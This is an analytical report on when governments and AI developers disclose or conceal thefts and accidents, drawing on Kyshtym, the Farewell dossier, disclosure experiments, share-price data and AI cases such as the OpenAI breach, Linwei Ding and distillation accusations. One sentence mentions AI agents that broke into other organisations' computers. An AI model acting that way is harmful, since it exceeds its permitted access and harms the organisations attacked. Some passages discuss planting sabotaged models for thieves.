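On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plant near Kyshtym, in the Ural Mountains, that made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. Rabl's *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Environment & Society Portal, 2012) states that fallout settled over 20,000 square kilometres, home to 270,000 people. The Soviet Union first admitted the explosion in June 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* gave the area as about 400 square miles (1,000 square kilometres) and reported that 10,000 people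 had to leave. The two areas may reflect different levels of contamination.

The CIA heard about the accident within months. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified files, describes a May 1958 CIA report that drew on accounts from Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels World's Fair. According to Rabl, the agency had a clear understanding of the accident by 1960 from informants and aerial photographs. The Western public learned of the disaster only in 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, an émigré Soviet scientist, wrote about it. In November 1977, an American citizens' group obtained CIA documents and accused the agency of keeping its knowledge secret for almost 20 years, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*.

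Once the CIA had heard about the accident, it resembled a theft in that both rival governments knew something had happened, and their silence mainly kept it from third parties. Moscow, however, could not be sure whether the Americans had found out.

This kind of uncertainty could damage negotiations. In the earlier bargaining example, a state that did not realise its rival had learned its secret might hold out for 0.8 of the stake when the rival would now concede at most 0.7, and so get nothing. The rival could correct the mistake by revealing what it knew, but this might expose its spies. None of the sources suggests that Kyshtym affected any actual negotiation.

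### Why the CIA may have kept quiet

Rabl believes the CIA wanted to protect the image of the new American nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford, where the United States made plutonium and stored the waste. If he is right, the agency helped Moscow keep its secret without any agreement between them, because both governments had domestic reasons to stay silent.

The most direct evidence is the CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a secret memo to the agency's director. A panel of advisers had suggested publishing an account of the accident, but officials recommended against it. They saw no pressure to release anything and feared the agency would get "caught in the middle" of the intense American debate about nuclear power and waste storage.

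The memo shows that domestic politics mattered in 1978, but not why the agency kept quiet around 1960, when publication could have endangered informants and drawn attention to American reconnaissance flights. Intelligence agencies also keep most of what they learn secret by default, which is enough to explain two decades of silence.

The memo also casts doubt on how well the CIA understood the accident. It refers to a reactor accident, calls a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event", and dismisses most of the agency's own reports as exaggeration or hearsay. Officials who had understood the accident since 1960 are unlikely to have written this in a secret memo to their own director.

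The advisers had wanted to publish an account to correct stories they thought were exaggerated. The CIA would have expected such an account to reassure Americans about nuclear power, so if its main aim had been to protect the nuclear industry, it should have favoured publication. It seems more likely that in 1978 the agency wanted to stay out of a political argument.

American government scientists also got Kyshtym wrong. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes a study by Stratton and colleagues, who thought a series of fairly minor incidents, made worse by rumour and sloppy practices, was much more probable than one great disaster. Soviet records released later showed that Medvedev had been closer to the truth. Rabl presents such statements as attempts to play down the accident, but they could have been honest mistakes. Scientists at Oak Ridge, another government laboratory, supported Medvedev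 in 1979, so the government had no agreed position.

A state that learned of an accident in a rival's AI programme might likewise keep quiet to avoid questions about its own. It might also misread the evidence, particularly if its experts thought such an accident was impossible.

### How the West hid its discovery of Soviet theft

In 1981 France and the United States learned that the KGB, the Soviet security service, was running a huge campaign to steal their technology, and they used this knowledge against the Soviet Union. The KGB had set up a unit called Directorate T in 1970 to collect Western science and technology. Its field officers were known as Line X. A few American officials had suspected an organised campaign, but their colleagues in intelligence told them there was no evidence.

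The evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel and engineer who evaluated the stolen material. He gave about 4,000 documents to French intelligence, which codenamed him Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him privately at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981. Weiss, an official on Reagan's National Security Council staff, recalls in *Duping the Soviets* that the documents named more than 200 Line X officers and showed that Line X had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what it sought, including Western technology for radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors.

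The Western governments could have expelled the officers at once, but in January 1982 Weiss proposed using the dossier's list of what the KGB still wanted. The CIA would let Line X obtain these items, altered to seem genuine on arrival but fail later. The CIA's director, William Casey, liked the plan, and Reagan was enthusiastic. According to Weiss, doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft.

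This case is the clearest exception to the claim that a victim's silence is not meant to keep information from the thief. Moscow knew what it had stolen, but it did not know that Washington had its list of the technology it wanted. A public accusation would have warned Moscow to change its methods and inspect its purchases. Weiss thought the plan could succeed even if the KGB found out, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X collected, including the parts that worked.

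The secrecy about detection was temporary. Casey later sent his deputy to warn NATO governments about Line X, and Weiss reports that this led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, less than two years after the Ottawa summit. After that, Moscow had to assume that the West knew about the thefts, but not necessarily that the West had tampered with the stolen goods.

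By then the Americans had lost their source. At about the time Weiss put his plan to Casey, Vetrov stabbed two people in a Moscow park, killing a fellow KGB officer. The investigation uncovered his spying, and the Soviets executed him in 1983. The secret also strained relations between the governments that shared it. When information about the dossier surfaced in France in 1985, Mitterrand suspected, wrongly according to Weiss, that Vetrov had been a CIA plant meant to test whether France would share the material, and he dismissed the head of the French service.

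The evidence for the theft is stronger than the evidence for the damage done by the faulty goods. Weiss, who was describing the success of his own idea in a CIA journal, wrote that the Soviets never detected the operation, but his colleague Thomas Reed wrote that they eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, another KGB veteran, Mikhail Leontyev, confirmed that undercover agents had bought banned Western equipment, but said the KGB had checked it thoroughly.

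### The disputed pipeline explosion

The most famous part of the story, a pipeline explosion, is also the least certain. In a 2004 memoir, Reed wrote that the CIA had doctored pipeline control software that the KGB wanted to steal from a Canadian supplier. He wrote that the software later reset pumps and valves until the pressure in a Siberian gas pipeline caused "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported that the CIA had approved the publication of these details, and that Reed dated the explosion to the summer of 1982.

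Vasily Pchelintsev, who in 1982 headed the KGB in the region where the explosion would probably have happened, called the story "rubbish". He remembered only one gas explosion there that year, near Tobolsk in April. A government commission blamed the builders for not putting a bend in the pipe to allow for temperature changes or weighting it down in the marsh. The pipe rose to the surface on a warm day, then shrank overnight in the cold and snapped. The fire spread to a second pipeline nearby. Nobody was hurt, and workers repaired the damage in a day. Neither pipeline carried gas to Western Europe.

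Pchelintsev had an obvious reason to deny that the CIA had fooled his service. But if Reed meant the April explosion, the Americans would have had only about three months after the plan was approved to alter the software, get the KGB to steal it and wait for the Soviets to install it. Weiss mentioned flawed turbines in his article, but no explosion. The National Security Archive dated the blast to around Halloween in *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), but said it had found no primary sources or government documents. *Cyber Attack* (2014) was sceptical because no witness had corroborated such an enormous explosion. The pipeline story is therefore unproven, but the evidence that the CIA supplied faulty goods does not depend on it.

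### When detection is worth more hidden than shown

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, studied a similar choice between revealing a secret military capability to gain political influence and hiding it to preserve its value in war. They argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if the opponent might struggle to counter it.

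Green and Long's earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives examples that involve detection. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret so that the Soviets would not make them quieter. After a spy ring told Moscow, the United States needed years to recover some of the ability it lost. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Disclosure was less risky in this case because the United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their air defence system's procedures and encryption.

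By the same reasoning, Washington was right to hide what it had learned from Vetrov. It had only one such source, and Moscow could easily have arrested him or changed its plans. If an AI model were stolen, whether the victim should hide what it knew would depend on how it had found out.

| How the victim detected the theft | Could it replace this method? | Could the thief counter it cheaply? | Better choice |
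| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A spy in the thief's laboratory | Hardly | Yes, by finding the spy | Hide |
| Secret access to the thief's computers | With difficulty | Yes, by closing the access | Hide |
| A secret passphrase that the model responds to | Yes, in later models | Yes, by retraining the model or keeping it offline | Hide until the test is done |
| Ordinary access logs at the developer | Yes | Not for records already saved | Show, if this does not reveal other defences |

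Hiding detection to sabotage a thief works only if the thief steals again. Faulty chips could reach Line X because it was still acquiring technology, but they didn't affect the designs it already had. Similarly, a robbed developer could plant a sabotaged version of its next model where the thief would find it, but the first stolen copy would still work. The sabotage would also have to go undetected in the thief's tests, and leaving a route open for the fake model could let the thief take the real one, much as the second intruder at OPM took the background files.

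Secrecy also makes it harder for a government to use what it knows. Green and Long observe that when only a few officials know about a capability, others can't include it in their plans. If a government told only its counterintelligence staff that a model had been stolen, its trade officials might negotiate chip exports without knowing that the chips could help the thief run it.

Holmes (2020) suggests in *Article Review 145* that a state can reveal a capability while hiding the technical details. Green and Long believe that the United States did this with stealth aircraft, letting Moscow learn that the technology worked while misleading it about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence that the Soviets had a system to counter stealth. But Green and Long rely partly on Weiss for their claim about the deception, so their work does not independently confirm his account.

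A victim could tell others that it had detected the theft without explaining how. Green and Long warn that opponents tend to disbelieve unproven claims about secret capabilities. One accurate detail might convince the thief. Allies would probably want more evidence, and if that evidence leaked, it could show the thief how the victim had found out.

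## Experiments, surveys and market data on the cost of disclosure

The bargaining example assumed that a victim that hid a theft and was found out would lose four times as much allied support as one that announced it. No study seems to have measured either loss for a stolen AI model. The nearest evidence covers how players in a laboratory treat a message that two audiences hear, how citizens react to cyberattacks and to government secrecy, and how far share prices fall when a hidden attack is revealed.

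### Two audiences in the laboratory

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested Farrell and Gibbons's model on 48 Princeton students. In each round a sender learned which of two situations was true and sent a one-word message about it to one or two listeners, who each chose between two actions. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and 20 in groups of three, changed partners and roles each time, and earned money according to their choices.

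A message that carries no information is true half the time. The theory therefore predicts that 50 percent of messages will be true when listeners have no reason to believe the sender, and 100 percent when the sender benefits from being honest.

| Case | Truthful in private, to each listener | Truthful in public | Theory for public | First listener acted on public message | Second listener did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
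| Full communication | 97%, 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96%, 72% | 92% | 100% | 97% | 17% |
| Subversion | 97%, 72% | 80% | 50% | 22% | 69% |
| Mutual discipline | 43%, 63% | 94% | 100% | 95% | 92% |
| No communication | 72%, 63% | 56% | 50% | 55% | 70% |

Senders changed their honesty as the theory predicted in all ten comparisons between a private and a public setting, and listeners changed their trust as predicted in eight.

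In the case called subversion, a robbed state would tell its ally the truth in private but not in public. Senders were honest 97 percent of the time in private and 80 percent in public, where the prediction was 50 percent. Yet in public, listeners in the ally's position acted on the message only 22 percent of the time and otherwise did the opposite. If they had always believed the message, they would have been right 80 percent of the time. Instead they were right only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance, so their suspicion hurt them more than the senders' lies did.

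Battaglini and Makarov found that departures from the theory tended to disappear with experience. Governments that have dealt with each other for decades have more experience than students in a 90-minute session.

Two of the private games more closely resemble a denial of theft. In these, the sender wanted the listener to take the same action whatever the truth was, just as a government would want the public to believe its weights are safe. In theory, listeners should have ignored such a sender, but they acted on the message 81 percent of the time in one game and 85 percent in the other, although only 43 and 63 percent of the messages were true. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that the conflict of interest was harder to notice because it arose in only one of the two situations. If citizens also overlook a government's conflict of interest, a public denial would work better than the theory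 predicts, though intelligence officials in an allied government are less likely to overlook it.

The students also knew what everyone stood to gain, whereas an ally has to guess how much a government would lose by admitting a theft. They changed partners every round, so no sender had a reputation to protect.

### Trust in government after an attack

In September 2020, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, disabled computers at Düsseldorf University Hospital in Germany. Three weeks later, Gomez and Shandler surveyed 707 people in the surrounding state. They compared people who knew about the attack with people who did not, after matching the two groups on background characteristics, which left 595 people. Those who knew were less confident that the government could prevent future cyberattacks, by about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 6, with a plausible range of 0.02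 to 0.37.

The penalty for this disclosed attack was small, and it may partly reflect other differences between people who follow the news and people who don't. The survey can't show whether concealment would have increased the penalty, because the attack became public within days.

Gomez and Shandler advise leaders to release more information after an attack, because people who understand the attack's limits feel less dread. The survey only modestly supports this advice. Knowing about the attack raised people's confidence by about 0.07 points by making them angrier, and lowered it by about 0.06 points by increasing their dread. These effects nearly cancel, so most of the fall in confidence must have another cause, and relieving dread would restore little of it. The advice also assumes that the details are reassuring, but after a theft of weights they would include the fact that nobody can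 get the copy back.

The survey concerned an attack that disabled equipment, and Gomez and Shandler deliberately left thefts of information out of their argument. Copying a model disrupts nothing the public can see, so the theft might attract less attention than a hospital shutdown. It might instead cause more lasting worry if people thought the thief could use the model against them.

More recent writing also treats lost trust as a main harm of cyberattacks. Schneier on Security's *Cyberattacks Shake Voters' Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party* (2025) argues that efforts to protect confidence must begin before an attack, because it is too late once doubt has taken hold. On this view, a government that first explained the risk of model theft when it admitted that a model had been stolen would have missed its best chance to protect confidence.

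### Demands for retaliation

A government may also hide a theft because it fears that voters will demand a dangerous response. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, described hypothetical attacks to survey respondents. They varied whether the attack was physical or digital, how much harm it did, when the victim discovered it and how certain the culprit's identity was. For both physical and digital attacks, support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the harm, but fell when discovery came late or the culprit's identity was uncertain.

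*Cyberattacks and public opinion* reports a similar result from an experiment with 2,025 American respondents, who supported retaliation less when attribution was less certain. However, they gave rival countries the benefit of the doubt less often than they gave it to allies, so Americans might not need much proof to blame China for a stolen model.

Victims of weight theft would often discover it late and might struggle to prove who did it. These results therefore suggest that voters would put less pressure on a government after a theft than after an open attack. That reduces one drawback of disclosure but also one of its benefits, because a government that wanted to punish the thief to deter others would have less public support for doing so.

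Researchers disagree about whether the size of the loss affects public support for retaliation. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented cases whose features vary at random. Americans supported retaliation in kind and were willing to go further as deaths and economic damage rose, or when the attacker was a state agency or a terrorist group. According to Inkstick, they thought billions of dollars of damage deserved the same response as several deaths. If Leal and Musgrave are right, public anger would depend partly on the value officials put on the stolen model, and officials could choose to play that value down.

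The SolarWinds hack, a real case of espionage discovered in 2020, is closer to weight theft. Russian intruders got into American government networks through a company's software. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, in The National Interest, reported a poll in which 42 percent of respondents preferred offensive retaliation, digital or physical, and another 42 percent preferred sanctions. When the poll described a hypothetical Russian operation that stole personal data in person, more than two thirds wanted offensive retaliation. People might thus react more strongly to a spy who carried the weights out of a building than to an intruder who copied them over a network. But the in-person operation was hypothetical, so the method of theft may not explain the whole difference.

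In later work, Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks make retaliation more likely but less intense. If so, a government whose model was stolen might still have to respond even if the thief denied it, but it would have less reason to fear being pushed into a major confrontation.

### When the public accepts secrecy

Opinion polls suggest that Americans dislike covert action. In a 2012 poll of 1,000 American adults about how to keep Iran from producing a nuclear weapon, more chose open military action than covert action. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick (2020) pointed out that such polls can't show whether people object to the secrecy itself or expect secret operations to fail. In three survey experiments, she described American operations abroad with the same circumstances and outcomes, and varied only whether the government had kept its involvement secret from the public. Respondents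 weakly preferred openness but cared much more about whether the operation succeeded.

This suggests that voters would blame their government mainly for losing a model to theft and only a little more for hiding the loss. The extra penalty for concealment could then be much smaller than the one assumed in the bargaining example. But Myrick's respondents judged operations that their government had chosen and that could succeed. A government that let a rival take its best model could not point to a success to justify its secrecy.

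She also found that the preference for openness was clearer when secrecy gave the government no operational advantage. Hiding a theft from the public often gives none, because the thief already knows about it. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick, 2023) found a similar pattern. People were generally averse to secret talks, but were more accepting when the talks involved sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less accepting when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

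These findings imply that silence would be easier to defend after an accident than after a theft. A government that had hidden an accident could say that it was keeping a weakness from its rival. A government that had hidden a theft could claim to be keeping something from its rival only if it had been concealing that it had detected the theft, as Washington did while it fed faulty technology to the KGB. Otherwise, voters would probably conclude that it had been avoiding embarrassment. This is an inference from how people judged other kinds of secrecy, because neither experiment included a stolen secret or an accident.

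Governments can also partly disclose a secret by leaking it through unnamed officials. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples in which such leaks raised support for the use of force, apparently because people inferred that the policy was succeeding. Unnamed officials could also reveal a theft or name a culprit, but this might not reassure people, since the leak would expose a failure.

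### Share prices after hidden and disclosed attacks

The only direct comparison of hidden and disclosed losses concerns companies. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) covers 276 attacks on 156 American listed firms between 2010 and 2015. It counts an attack as withheld if the firm had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. It measures each firm's share price against the wider market.

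| Type of attack | Number | Change over three days | Change over 30 trading days | Average severity (0 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed by the firm | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% | 4.32 |
| Withheld, then discovered | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% | 4.92 |
| Immaterial, according to the firm | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% | 3.08 |

Only the falls after withheld attacks were statistically significant. The result fits Dye's theory that managers withhold the worst news. But the gap between 3.56 and 0.72 percent doesn't measure the penalty for concealment, because the withheld attacks did more damage to begin with. Among the few firms that published an estimate, the damage averaged 1.81 percent of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62 percent for disclosed ones.

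With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of concealing an attack from the effect of the damage it did. When Amir and colleagues controlled for reported damage, using 38 firms, withheld attacks were still associated with share returns 2.3 percentage points lower over three days than immaterial ones. But this difference could have been due to chance, as could the 2.8-point difference over the longer period. They then compared states, because some American states require firms to report breaches to the state's attorney general, which should affect whether a firm withholds an attack but not how bad the attack is. They found no negative effect from withholding itself, but this test is weak. Firms in the states with the requirement withheld only about six attacks, and the short-term estimate implausibly implied that withholding *raised* share prices. Investors may punish concealment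 itself, but these data can't establish that they do.

Who revealed the attack seems to have mattered more than how long the firm waited. In the 20 cases where a firm waited at least two weeks and then disclosed the attack itself, its shares did no worse on average than those of firms that disclosed sooner. When an outsider exposed an attack that the firm had known about for more than two weeks, shares fell by 4.83 percent, compared with 1.30 percent when the outsider exposed it sooner. This is consistent with the bargaining example's assumption that a late confession does less harm than exposure. But firms may have confessed late mainly when the attack was mild.

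The sample also leaves out attacks that remained secret. Amir and colleagues compared the known breaches with totals that security companies had reported without naming the victims. About 38 percent of breaches in the information industry were publicly known, roughly eight times the average rate, which implies an average of about 5 percent. A listed firm's chance of exposure was probably higher than that average, because many of the unnamed victims were probably private companies, which attract less scrutiny. Still, the share-price data could be missing many attacks that were successfully concealed. The average withheld attack was less damaging than the 3.56 percent suggests if the attacks that stayed hidden were milder than those that came out, and more damaging if they were worse.

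Amir and colleagues also use the two price falls to estimate that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is at least a 40 percent chance that one has occurred. They double the 0.72 percent fall to estimate the worst news that managers would still disclose, then divide the result by the 3.56 percent fall. The doubling assumes that all losses up to this limit are equally likely, and without it the estimate is 20 percent. Using the firms' own damage figures instead of share prices gives 69 percent. These estimates are too uncertain to serve as a threshold for governments, but they support the view that suspicion pushes firms to disclose.

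Most of the attacks, 206 of the 276, exposed confidential information such as card details or medical records. Another 58 were in a group that included intellectual property thefts and attacks that interrupted services. Shares fell 0.77 percent over three days after attacks in this second group and 0.30 percent after breaches of confidential information. But the type of attack made no clear difference once Amir and colleagues allowed for severity and the kind of firm. The theft of a frontier model could hurt its developer far more than most of these attacks, since the model may be its main product. Any fall in the developer's share price might not last long, however. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, found only a short-lived market reaction when firms disclosed their first hack, although the hack affected their policies for up to five years.

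These figures are of some use to a developer deciding whether to tell its investors about a theft, but much less to a government. A share price reflects the theft's cost to the firm's owners. It would reflect little of the harm to an alliance, or of the shift in power if a rival state used the model.

### How allied governments react

Evidence on allied governments seems to consist only of individual cases. Japan's request that the United States remove its U-2s followed an exposed spying operation, not a failure to protect a secret, and Mitterrand's mistaken suspicion of the CIA over Vetrov involved no loss. Neither case shows how much an ally would punish a partner for losing a secret, or how much more for hiding the loss.

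The surveys and share prices are poor evidence of how an ally would react to disclosure. An investor who loses confidence in a firm can sell its shares in minutes, but an ally may depend on the victim for intelligence, computing power or military protection, so it would have good reason to avoid a public quarrel. It might quietly share less instead. Researchers would find this hard to observe, and the victim might not notice it for some time either.

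## What has been disclosed about attempts to take AI models

AI companies' own losses are more direct evidence of who hears about such events, and when. The public cases involve stolen design discussions at OpenAI, files that a Google engineer copied, Chinese firms' distillation of American models, and AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. None of them is a confirmed theft of frontier weights.

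### OpenAI's intrusion of 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting that April but did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement agencies. The New York Times reported this account in July 2024, citing two unnamed people. The Star, in Malaysia, also ran the report, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

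The same two people said the executives saw no need to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They said the executives did not treat the breach as a national security matter because they believed the hacker was a private person with no apparent link to another state. OpenAI told Business Insider that it had found and fixed the underlying security problem.

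If the executives were right that the hacker had no link to a foreign state, OpenAI had a better reason to keep the theft from the public than a company robbed by a rival state would have, because an announcement could have alerted foreign buyers. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI kept the news from the FBI. The company decided the FBI didn't need to know because it saw no foreign link, though the FBI was much better placed to find one. If the executives were wrong, OpenAI left the American government unaware of a theft that the state behind the hacker already knew about.

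The breach stayed secret for 15 months after the staff meeting. One employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had written a memo to the board after the breach, arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said the company's stated reason was leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to it. He then alluded to the breach on a podcast before the newspaper published the details. A company that tells its whole staff about a theft should expect the news to get out eventually, especially if some employees think it responded badly.

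At the time, a theft may have seemed less serious than it would now. According to The Star, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in June 2024 that someone else owning the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society, though it might help a bad actor later.

### The Google engineer

Google's loss became public through the prosecution of Linwei Ding, whom it had hired as a software engineer in 2019. According to the original indictment, as described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he copied confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files covered the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large models, but prosecutors did not say that he took any model weights. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another.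 In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reported the engineer's arrest in March 2024 on four charges, which the attorney general, Merrick Garland, announced at a lawyers' conference. The public learned of the theft about three months after the download and more than 21 months after the first upload. It is unclear how much of that time Google knew about the theft without disclosing it, because the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a press release on the trial, doesn't give the date when Google noticed the copying or told the FBI. Google has said that it cooperated with the investigation, and once a company does that, prosecutors largely decide when the public learns of a theft.

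In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official said he had stolen the technology "on behalf of China's government". But in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. Some of the prosecution's most striking evidence came from after that period, in late 2023, when he applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

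The ruling does not settle whether any Chinese official knew about the theft before Garland announced it. If none did, Beijing learned of it from the American government. The case also shows that if a victim publicly blames a rival state early to rally its allies, a court may later find its evidence insufficient.

Public disclosure led to only a light punishment. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. He said the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was. In the earlier bargaining example, much of the value of disclosure came from deterring the next thief, and a sentence this short probably adds little deterrence. In October, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade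 secret theft* that the US government had also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, the State Department did so while Ding was appealing his conviction.

Prosecution suited this case because Ding was in California and prosecutors could describe the stolen secrets by category without publishing them. A foreign intelligence officer who copied a model from abroad would probably never stand trial, so the victim's government would have less reason to disclose its evidence.

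### Accusations of distillation

American companies and officials have been far more open about distillation. They made four major public accusations against Chinese firms in 2026.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Scale alleged | Next Trump–Xi meeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts | About three months later |
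| April | White House | Foreign entities, mainly in China | "Industrial-scale" | The following month |
| July | White House | Moonshot AI | "Large scale" | About two months later |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges | Later the same month |

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges with its model Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The firms gained access through resellers that ran networks of fake accounts, and one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic identified the firms from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It matched some of the metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot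 staff, and traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers.

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and so could study how a distiller works. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. By publishing what it had learned, Anthropic gave up any advantage it had from MiniMax not knowing it had been caught.

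The White House made its first accusation in a memo by Michael Kratsios, its science and technology policy director. According to TechRadar's *We will be taking action to protect American innovation*, he wrote that the government had information about deliberate campaigns to distil American frontier systems. The September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), went further by naming firms and the models they had targeted. The agencies called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it, but did not say that Beijing had ordered it.

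Some details in the advisory can't be right. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025. These errors don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's records independently support for three of the six firms. But they give the accused an easy way to attack the advisory, and an ally checking the claims would want to see the underlying evidence.

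China rejected the accusations. CNN quoted the Chinese embassy in Washington as saying that the United States was "hyping" distillation to attack the progress of China's AI industry. The next day a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited that progress to China's self-reliance and told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. She also said the two countries should cooperate more on AI.

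### Did Washington use the accusations as leverage?

The April memo came shortly before President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing, and the September advisory came shortly before the two met in Washington. One explanation is that American officials wanted something to bargain with. They could threaten to punish the firms, then offer to hold back in return for concessions.

The dates are only weak evidence that the government timed its accusations for leverage. About 30 weeks passed between Anthropic's report and the September meeting, and the roughly five weeks before each of the two meetings make up a third of that period. If the government had made its three accusations at random times, there would have been about a 26 percent chance that at least two fell in those weeks. Even if a leverage strategy were certain to produce this pattern, the pattern would be less than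 four times as likely under that strategy as by chance.

The July accusation fits the leverage explanation less well. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that the White House had accused Moonshot of theft just as American companies were campaigning against premature restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A domestic argument over Chinese open-weight models could explain the accusation even if it had nothing to do with a summit.

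Washington also sanctioned Chinese firms over alleged support for Iran's military days before Trump was due in Beijing for a summit, according to South China Morning Post's *US sanctions 9 mainland China and Hong Kong entities* (2026). The timing fits several explanations. Officials may have been collecting bargaining chips on every subject, each department may have followed its own timetable, or officials who opposed a deal with China may have wanted to publish accusations beforehand to make concessions harder for the president.

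A statement by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is better evidence than the timing. Responding to the advisory, he wrote that when distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". (The Entity List restricts American exports to the firms on it.) He could later carry out or withdraw this threat, as bargaining requires. But he did not publicly say what China could do to avoid the penalties, and there may have been no private demand either.

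A public accusation was an odd choice if Washington mainly wanted Beijing to restrain its firms. In Kurizaki's model, a government can yield more easily to a private threat than to a public one. By September, China had publicly called the claims an attack on its industry, so ordering the firms to stop would have looked like a confession. The advisory was also meant to help American companies spot distillation and to get them to share what they found. It recommended that they subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. This resembles the faulty technology that the CIA fed to the KGB, except that the agencies announced the tactic. A distiller that reads the advisory may test its data more carefully, or it may trust the data less and discard some of it.

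### Why companies admit distillation more readily than weight theft

A developer can reveal distillation without admitting a breach, because the distiller used a service the developer sells, though under false names and against its rules. The evidence comes largely from the developer's own account records, so it can publish the main findings without exposing a spy or secret access to the thief's network. If a rival had copied the weights, the developer would have to explain how an intruder reached its most valuable files, and the government might have to hide how it found out.

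Publicity also helps more against distillation than against the theft of weights. Distillation requires continued access to a model's answers, so other companies can respond by closing accounts and comparing suspicious traffic. Anthropic said it was passing technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Closing an account does not disable a stolen copy of the weights, though a warning might still help other developers protect theirs.

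Disclosing distillation can even help a developer's case in policy debates. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China, and argued that people had wrongly taken rapid progress by Chinese laboratories as a sign that the limits were failing. It said that much of this progress came from American models, and that distilling them on a large scale also takes advanced chips. The accusation therefore supported a policy that the company already favoured, which is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them. Admitting that a rival had stolen its weights would raise doubts about the company itself. In terms of Farrell and Gibbons's model, a developer probably gains with both the government and the public by admitting distillation, but it might disclose weight theft only to the government.

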